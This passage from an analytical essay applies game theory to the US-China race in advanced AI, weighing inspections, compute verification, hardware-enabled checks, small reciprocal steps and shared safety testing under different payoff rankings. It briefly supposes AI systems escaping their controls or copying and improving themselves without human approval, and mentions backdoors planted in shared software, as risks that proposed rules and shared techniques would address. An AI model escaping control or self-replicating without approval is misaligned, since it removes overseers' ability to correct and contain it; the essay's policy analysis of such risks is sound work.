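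The third row shows that even a government that most wanted mutual restraint would usually be too nervous to admit inspectors before its rival did. The fact that neither Washington nor Beijing has done so is therefore very weak evidence against assurance. The fourth row shows how much a government could reveal through a single act that required sacrifice.

Domestic motives weaken the evidence further. If a government with any ranking would have accepted the channel to get tariff cuts or farm sales, the four percentages in the first row should be nearly equal, and its acceptance should not change the analyst's estimate. The same applies to the chip restrictions if the Nvidia scandal would have led to them anyway. A concession is the strongest evidence of a government's ranking when it hurts that government at home or gains it nothing in trade.

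Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with the tariff cuts and the trade truce still unsettled. An offer to exchange chips for verified limits on AI development would be the strongest evidence of the three possible outcomes considered here about how officials see the payoffs. A definition of an AI incident that covered each country's own labs would be weaker evidence, and another general promise of human control would add little.

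## Which interventions fit which game

It is uncertain how Washington and Beijing rank the outcomes, so anyone who proposes a policy has to work out its effects under each possible ranking. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that wary governments are more likely to cooperate if they gain more from mutual restraint (a higher R), lose less when they alone show restraint (a higher S), gain less by exploiting the other side (a lower T), suffer more from a mutual race (a lower P), or become more confident that the other side will hold back. Which of these changes helps most depends on the game.

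### Assurance: making it safe to hold back

Two governments with the assurance ranking need evidence about each other rather than threats, because neither wants to race against a restrained rival. Inspections provide that evidence and limit the damage when trust turns out to be misplaced. With an R of 4, a T of 3, a P of 2 and an S of −5, the trust threshold is 88%. If inspectors discover a secret race after a fifth of the contest, and the deceived government then races too, restraining alone is worth −5 for a fifth of the time and 2 for the rest, or 0.6 on average. Racing alone is worth 3 and then 2, or 2.2 on average, so the trust threshold falls to 44%. Even slow inspections can therefore halve the trust that restraint requires, as long as the rival cannot win before inspectors notice.

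A state that can survive being cheated has a similar advantage without inspectors because, as Jervis explains, it can wait to see what its rival does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would be catastrophic. America's seven-month lead in AI could serve as such a margin, but only for officials who doubt that a rival could turn a few months' advantage into lasting dominance.

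Inspectors also need a definition of cheating. Oye notes that the superpowers disagreed widely about what broke the terms of détente, the easing of Cold War tension in the 1970s, which made it hard to answer violations in kind. For AI, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to account for all AI chips beyond that amount. The paper assesses only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, which may be harder to overcome.

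*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows how much work verification could involve. Under its draft treaty, authorities would be monitoring every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10 and every cluster above 100 by day 100. Inspectors would accompany major chip transfers, interview people who build data centres, and investigate sites that use unusual amounts of electricity, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants. After that, the main task would be to find secret state projects. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, enough for more than 6,000 clusters of just over 100.

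Inspections that work today may stop working. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either side gains from the pause, but growth in computing power shortens the time left to respond. If a violator's computing power doubles, a secret training run that took six months takes three.

Chinese officials who regard trust as a condition for cooperation may see inspectors as spies. Negotiators dealt with this problem in the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, using standard sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country could check the aircraft before the flight or supply its own (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). An AI agreement could similarly let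 inspectors confirm how much computing power a training run used without seeing the model.

Governments can also reassure each other by protecting themselves in ways that don't threaten others. Jervis points out that Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy threatened every country with a coast. Some forms of protection in AI have the same problem. Chip controls can lower America's trust threshold, but they could also lower China's S, because China would fall further behind if America cheated. If China's S fell from −5 to −10, its threshold would rise from 88% to 92%. An agreement requires both governments to be willing to stop, and the controls would make Washington more willing but Beijing less. Repairing software flaws in power grids and hospitals would raise America's S without lowering China's.

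### Prisoner's dilemma: making cheating a bad bargain

In a prisoner's dilemma, better information about the rival's intentions does not help, because each government would exploit a rival it knew would show restraint. The two can still reach mutual restraint if cheating is penalized, if the payoffs change, or if they expect to face the same choice again.

Suppose the game repeats, and each government restrains until the other races, then races for good. Call w the weight a government puts on the next round compared with the current one, from 0 to 1. It reflects both the government's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Permanent restraint is worth R / (1 − w). Cheating is worth T in the current round and P in every later one, or T + wP / (1 − w). Restraint is at least as good when

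R / (1 − w) ≥ T + wP / (1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives R ≥ (1 − w)T + wP, which rearranges to

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1, this threshold is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2), or one half. A government that values the next round at least half as much as this one has no reason to cheat. S does not appear in the condition, but it still matters because permanent racing is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Repetition gives each government grounds to trust the other, but each still has to believe that the other will follow the restrained strategy, which is why Jervis analyses the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in much the same way as the stag hunt.

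The condition applies when each government sees cheating after one round. If detection takes k rounds, the cheat collects T in each of them, and wᵏ must be at least one half. That requires w to be at least 0.71 for two rounds and 0.84 for four. If a round is a year and an official sees a 30% chance each year that someone will reach AGI and end the contest, w can be no higher than 0.7. Restraint can then hold if cheating is detected within a year, but not if detection takes two, because 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. Inspections therefore have to detect cheating faster when officials expect AGI sooner.

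Building checks into chips could leave a defector less time to act. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that a state could still defect suddenly from an agreement that relies only on verification. But if the checks worked almost in real time, the state would have to do something decisive very quickly, perhaps within hours. Superintelligence might make that possible, but it would be much harder to do in a few hours than in a year.

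Oye also argues that repetition promotes cooperation only if the payoffs stay much the same from round to round. Yearly military budgets roughly meet this condition, but a surprise attack does not, because it changes the payoffs in later rounds. An official who expects AI to keep improving with no finish line sees a competition more like the budgets, while one who expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest sees one more like the attack. Oye further expects leaders in their final term to put less weight on the future. If he is right, Chinese retaliation that would arrive after January 2029 may deter Trump less than it would deter a president who could run again.

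Negotiators can get each side to give more weight to future cooperation by dividing a deal into small parts. In Oye's example, the two sides in a sale of a billion barrels of oil for $30 billion are less tempted to cheat if they split it into a series of payments and deliveries. A one-year pause in large training runs could similarly become twelve one-month pauses, each conditional on inspections of the month before.

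A penalty can deter cheating even when governments put little weight on future rounds. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d and the penalty is worth f, cheating in a single round is no longer worthwhile when d × f exceeds T − R. With the ranks above and a 50% chance of detection, f must be more than 2, the difference between racing alone and a mutual race. No world authority could impose such a penalty, but the two governments could link AI to a subject on which they already deal with each other repeatedly. Washington and Beijing keep renewing a trade truce, so either could threaten to let it lapse if the other cheated on AI. Giving the AI talks to trade officials makes this kind of threat easier to carry out, but a trade dispute over soybeans could then bring down an AI agreement.

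Oye also borrows an idea from the economist Oliver Williamson, who studied how companies make promises believable by buying specialised equipment that would be worthless if the partnership ended. A Chinese laboratory that depended on rented American computing power would have a similar stake in an AI agreement. Washington therefore gave up some future leverage when it restricted such rentals in November. But Oye warns that a state that limits its own gains from cheating often becomes easier to exploit, so Beijing has an obvious reason to refuse such dependence.

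Sharing the prize would change the payoffs directly. In the RAND model's prisoner's dilemma, racing alone gained 20, a quarter of the gap of 80 between first and second place, and cost 10. If an agreement guaranteed the loser enough of the benefits to narrow the gap to 30, racing alone would gain only 7.5, less than its cost. The payoff for racing alone (T) would then be 82.5 and the payoff for mutual restraint (R) 85, so the game would become an assurance game.

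Jervis describes a similar guarantee for white Rhodesians, who would have received a fair price for their property if they left. If most were willing to stay as long as the others did, and each feared being among the last to leave, the guarantee would have made them more likely to stay. An AI guarantee would be harder to believe, because a country with superintelligence could break its promise. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports Stafford and Trager's finding that when two competitors are not too close in capability, the leader can gain by sharing some of its technology with the laggard if the laggard leaves the race in return. The laggard would then receive its share at once rather than depend on a promise.

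All these methods weaken as more countries join. If Washington punished a Chinese violation by racing again, it would also endanger every government that had kept the agreement, and some of them might then abandon it too. Oye proposes an institution that defines violations and lets members punish only the violator. During the Cold War, Japan and the members of NATO kept a joint list of goods that none of them should sell to the Soviet Union, so they had no need to retaliate over sales the list allowed.

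### Chicken: an agreed way to swerve

Players of chicken already fear a mutual race most. Their difficulty is deciding who should yield, and repetition can make it worse. Oye explains that a player who expects more contests may refuse to yield now to build a reputation that will make others yield later. A credible promise to answer restraint with restraint and racing with racing can offset this, but the player who makes it must be willing to end up in a mutual race.

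An agreed rule can settle who yields without a contest of nerves. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on how their warships should behave when they met at sea, so that captains did not have to see who would turn away first. A rule for AI could be triggered by an event instead of singling out a country. For example, any developer whose system escaped its controls would have to halt until inspectors understood why. The leading country would probably reach such events first and have to stop more often, so it would want something in return. If T, R, S and P are ranked 4, 3, 2 and 1, two governments that took turns yielding would each average 3, the same as from mutual restraint.

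A crisis channel could prevent an accident from turning into a war, but it also makes a mutual race less dangerous, which raises P. If P rises above S, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither government has a reason to yield, so both are more likely to race. Making second place more bearable, for instance by guaranteeing the loser access to the winner's medical and scientific AI, raises S instead, which preserves the reason to yield.

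### Deadlock: changing the stakes

In a deadlock, enforcement and trust don't help, because both sides prefer racing to mutual restraint. Oye considers the word "cooperation" meaningless in such cases and says that if even one government has this preference, no mutual gain is possible. The two sides could have something to negotiate only if the payoffs, or officials' beliefs about them, changed.

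The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han shows how beliefs about danger could change the game. Their race is a deadlock when the risk of a setback is low. Mutual safety becomes better than mutual haste once the maximum risk passes about 13%, but racing alone remains better than mutual safety until the maximum risk reaches about 51%, assuming that each player makes the same choice throughout. Between those two levels, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. An official who comes to see AI as somewhat more dangerous may therefore start to want an agreement but still want to cheat on it, and reassurance would not help without enforcement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result by Fudenberg and Koh, who model two firms advancing toward a rising safety threshold. The firms race forever when risk is low, but not when it is high.

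Governments have tried to change a rival's view of the stakes before. In the SALT I nuclear arms talks of 1969 to 1972, American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction. Oye calls such efforts "instructional" strategies. Officials in Beijing would suspect that an American lecture on AI risk was an attempt to slow China down. Bessent's account suggests that Chinese officials learned more from mishaps with their own models.

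Capabilities matter because a deadlock depends on the benefits that a slowdown would sacrifice. If safety tests took days rather than months, or if most of the gains in medicine and industry came from existing models, a limit on new models would sacrifice less, and R could rise above P. A concession on another subject could also raise R above P. With T, P, R and S ranked 4, 3, 2 and 1, a tariff cut conditional on mutual restraint and worth more than 1 to each side would turn the deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma.

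### The price of a wrong diagnosis

A policy that suits one game can do harm in another. Suppose the United States has the assurance ranking, with an S of −5, and must choose a policy without knowing whether China shares that ranking or wants to race alone. If the United States races, China will see this and race too.

| American policy | Payoff if China would also restrain | Payoff if China wants to race alone |
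|---|---|---|
| Restrain without inspections | 4 | −5 |
| Race | 2 | 2 |
| Restrain, with inspections that expose cheating after a fifth of the contest | 4 | 0.6 |

Offering unchecked restraint to a government that wants to race alone lowers a government's payoff by 7, from 2 to −5. Racing against a government that would have restrained itself lowers it by 2, from 4 to 2. Officials are therefore sensible to err on the side of suspicion when there are no inspections. With inspections, misplaced trust lowers the payoff by only 1.4, less than misplaced suspicion does. The case for leaning toward pressure is weaker than it looks if a government could build inspections and has not tried.

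The Agreed Framework with North Korea is an example of the more damaging error, if Canbolat and Dyson are right about what the Kims wanted. Better inspections would not have changed those aims, but they might have exposed the secret uranium enrichment earlier.

Pressure on a government that would have held back is harder to recognise as a mistake afterwards, because the race it provokes seems to justify it. Treating an assurance game as chicken can also provoke a race. An official who thinks China will yield to a show of determination has reason to declare that America will never slow down. A Chinese official with the assurance ranking who believed this would race. In a real game of chicken, however, reassurance can backfire by encouraging the rival to press on.

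Mistaking a deadlock for a prisoner's dilemma mostly wastes time. Negotiators might spend years designing penalties for breaking a treaty that neither government wants. The mistake does more harm if the talks persuade legislators or allies that someone is already dealing with the problem.

### A test that costs little

A government that is unsure about its rival could copy the rival's moves, which seems safe and fair. Plous tested this in the 1987 experiment, where participants faced either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma and played against one of two strategies. Status Quo matched the participant's moves, and Disarmament Initiatives did the same after a period of unconditional cooperation.

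Matching kept competitive behaviour, attitudes and emotions going in both games. This makes sense, because two players who copy each other and are already racing will race indefinitely, even if both would rather stop. Opening with unconditional cooperation led to significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that the other side's response to an opening move is evidence of which game it thinks it is in. But participants in an experiment risk much less than governments do, since generosity could not leave their country defenceless.

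The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed something similar for the Cold War in 1962. A government would announce a series of small conciliatory steps in advance, without bargaining over them, and continue only if the other side responded. Peace Magazine's *Riding the Nuclear Tiger* describes how President Kennedy tried this in 1963 by suspending American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev stopped jamming Western broadcasts, halted production of Soviet bombers and announced a moratorium of his own. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within weeks. But one success after the fright of the Cuban missile crisis proves little about other rivals, and an explosion in the atmosphere is much easier to detect from abroad than a training run. A government also shouldn't expect quick results. Jervis (1988), in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, cites Osgood for the view that one or two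 cooperative acts are unlikely to break a spiral of hostility.

The arithmetic favours small steps. Take an R of 4, a P of 2 and an S of 1. A government restrains itself on one tenth of the full scale, for example by halting its largest training runs for five weeks instead of a year. If the rival doesn't return the step, the government loses a tenth of the difference between P and S, or 0.1. If the rival does return it, and the two go on to a single full round of mutual restraint, the government gains the difference between R and P, which is 2. Call q the chance that the rival returns the step. Leaving aside the small benefit of the step itself, it pays when

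2q > 0.1(1 − q),

which means that q must be more than 0.1 / 2.1, or about 5%. If S is −5, an unreturned step costs 0.7, and q must be more than 0.7 / 2.7, or about 26%. With a T of 3, full restraint would require a trust of 50% in one case and 88% in the other. A government far too suspicious to stop altogether can therefore have good reason to try a small step.

The weakness of this plan is that a rival that intends to cheat can return the small step, wait for the government to adopt full restraint, and then race alone. If every rival would return the step, returning it is not evidence of good faith, and the government enters the full round with the same doubts as before.

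The answer is to choose the size of the step more carefully. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. Suppose both governments decide on the step at the same time, and each sees a 20% chance that the other is sincere. A cheat has payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for T, R, P and S. It takes part in the hope of gaining 2 later by exploiting a sincere rival, so its expected gain is 20% of 2, or 0.4. It also loses 1 times the size of the step, whatever the other side does, so it will join in any step smaller than 0.4. A sincere government expects the same 0.4 from later mutual restraint, but its expected loss is only 0.6 times the size of the step, because it prefers mutual restraint to exploiting its rival. It will therefore accept a step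 of up to 0.67, so a step between 0.4 and 0.67 will attract sincere governments but not cheats.

| Payoff for restraining alone (S) | A cheat refuses steps larger than | A sincere government accepts steps smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| −5 | 0.069 | 0.074 |

A step between the two limits separates sincere governments from cheats. When S is 1, the one-tenth step is too small to separate them. When S is −5, it is too large for a sincere government to take if it sees only a 20% chance of good faith, as the 26% threshold implied. A suitable step always exists, but it is hard to find when being cheated does a lot of harm.

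Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a later version of Kydd's model on 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates. The computer made each player either benign, with assurance payoffs, or hostile, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and told them the chance that their partner was benign. First-round stakes ranged from one-fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. Hostile players made more than 40% of the cooperative first moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, but only about 15% when they were highest, so cooperating at low stakes helped hostile players hide their intentions. Benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

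Participants cooperated far less than the model predicts, even though Yoder and Haynes had chosen values that favoured cooperation. When each partner had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60% to 80% of benign pairs ended in conflict even after moderate stakes. Kydd's claim that initial mistrust does not prevent reassurance did not hold in the experiment. Governments have more information and time than students in a laboratory, but they have more to lose, and Washington and Beijing would start with little trust.

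Once a rival has reciprocated a step, a government can protect itself further by raising the stakes gradually instead of moving straight to full restraint. A rival that cheats then gains only from the current step. Domestic steps are also less risky than steps whose benefits depend on the rival. If Washington made its 30-day reviews of new models compulsory, American users would be safer even if China did nothing, so the US would lose little if China didn't reciprocate. For the same reason, Beijing would learn little about America's intentions from the step.

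### Measures that survive a wrong diagnosis

Since it is uncertain which game applies, measures that help under several payoff rankings, such as fast detection of cheating, are worth more than those that fit only one. The table ranks each game's outcomes from 4 to 1 and assumes that inspectors expose a secret race a fifth of the way through the contest, after which the other side races too.

| Game | R | T without inspections | T with inspections | Can mutual restraint hold? |
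|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 4 | 3 | 2.2 | Yes, and it takes less trust |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 1.6 | Yes, if each believes the other would race in reply |
| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | No |

In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections bring T below R, which turns the game into assurance. Apart from deadlock, the case for inspections is weakest in chicken, where a deceived government would do better to give way than to race in reply, so its threat to race is hard to believe. An American official who can't tell whether Beijing has the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance ranking could support inspections either way.

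Common safety tests for all models would help even in a deadlock. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that a neutral standards body define tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and that authorised auditors certify models that pass. The United States could require cloud providers and websites that distribute models to host only certified ones, and the rule would cover open Chinese models too. Americans would be safer whatever Beijing did, and China could copy the system or rely on it. MacCarthy offers this as an alternative to each country banning the other's models. A US ban would be costly for American firms, since Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models. The tests would not slow a laboratory that kept its best model to itself.

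Rivals can also share devices that prevent accidents. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. An accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans however either side ranked the outcomes, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share a technique that reliably stopped AI from copying or improving itself without human approval. The incident channel is also useful under any ranking, because one side's accident can endanger the other.

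### Correcting what officials believe

Jervis complained in 1988 that game theorists take preferences as given and neglect how they form and change. This matters for AI because many officials do not seem to have compared all four outcomes. Jervis found a precedent in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author set out what would follow if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered that neither might build. Yet he admitted that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, which means it would have been better if neither had. Asking officials to rank a verified joint slowdown against an open race might show some of them that they are not in the deadlock they seem to describe.

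Shared evidence about the dangers of AI would be relevant to whether T is above R, as long as it concerned each country's own systems and not just the rival's. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a drawback of sharing such evidence. In the model, a laboratory can warn others about a dangerous capability only after finding verifiable evidence of it. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it also reveals progress, and a rival may respond by investing sooner. Laboratories with more advanced research therefore withhold warnings more often. Ding finds that voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk of accidents when the sender's only reason for warning is to reduce a shared risk. Extra rewards for warning can undo this result, so a government that wanted more warnings should be careful about rewarding them.

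*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* summarises research in which publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk, except in highly competitive races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. But Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace.

Officials should therefore decide what to share by considering what it would reveal. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), which covers the two countries' government institutes for testing AI, finds that sharing detailed pre-release test results would build trust and agreement about what the best models can do. But leaked testing methods could help criminals draw out the abilities being tested for, and an estimate that a model is good at some form of misuse could help them choose which model to steal. The paper also warns that sharing some results without developers' consent could damage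 the institutes' relations with them. These problems arise even among friendly institutes and would be worse between rivals.

Joint testing can avoid some of the risks of working with a rival on AI safety. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists took part in the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The experiment tested the measuring methods as much as the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues recommend a similar focus for AI. They consider four risks of cooperation: advancing dangerous capabilities in general, helping the rival catch up, exposing sensitive information, and giving the rival a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in shared software. Research on verification methods and common protocols carries comparatively little of these risks. American and Chinese engineers could begin by testing published Chinese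 models, which both can already download, to see whether they reach the same verdict about the same model. Matching verdicts would show each side that it could rely on the other's tests, and the engineers would discover any mismatch before an agreement depended on those tests.

Unofficial talks can address the attributed ranking, which is the part of a perceived game that documents and chip rules reveal least about. Officials who negotiate in public can't easily say what they would accept if the other side stopped, because the answer might weaken their position. Scholars and former officials can, for example in the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua. Researchers also have working relationships to build on. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American papers about AI safety. But the participants may not know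 what their leaders think, and some may repeat their government's line. Lin and Ralston's results also suggest that reassurance that sways think tank researchers may not sway former policymakers. Unofficial talks are therefore more likely to correct a ranking if serving officials help write the questions and receive the answers, for example on whether their counterparts would accept a ceiling on self-improving AI that inspectors could check.
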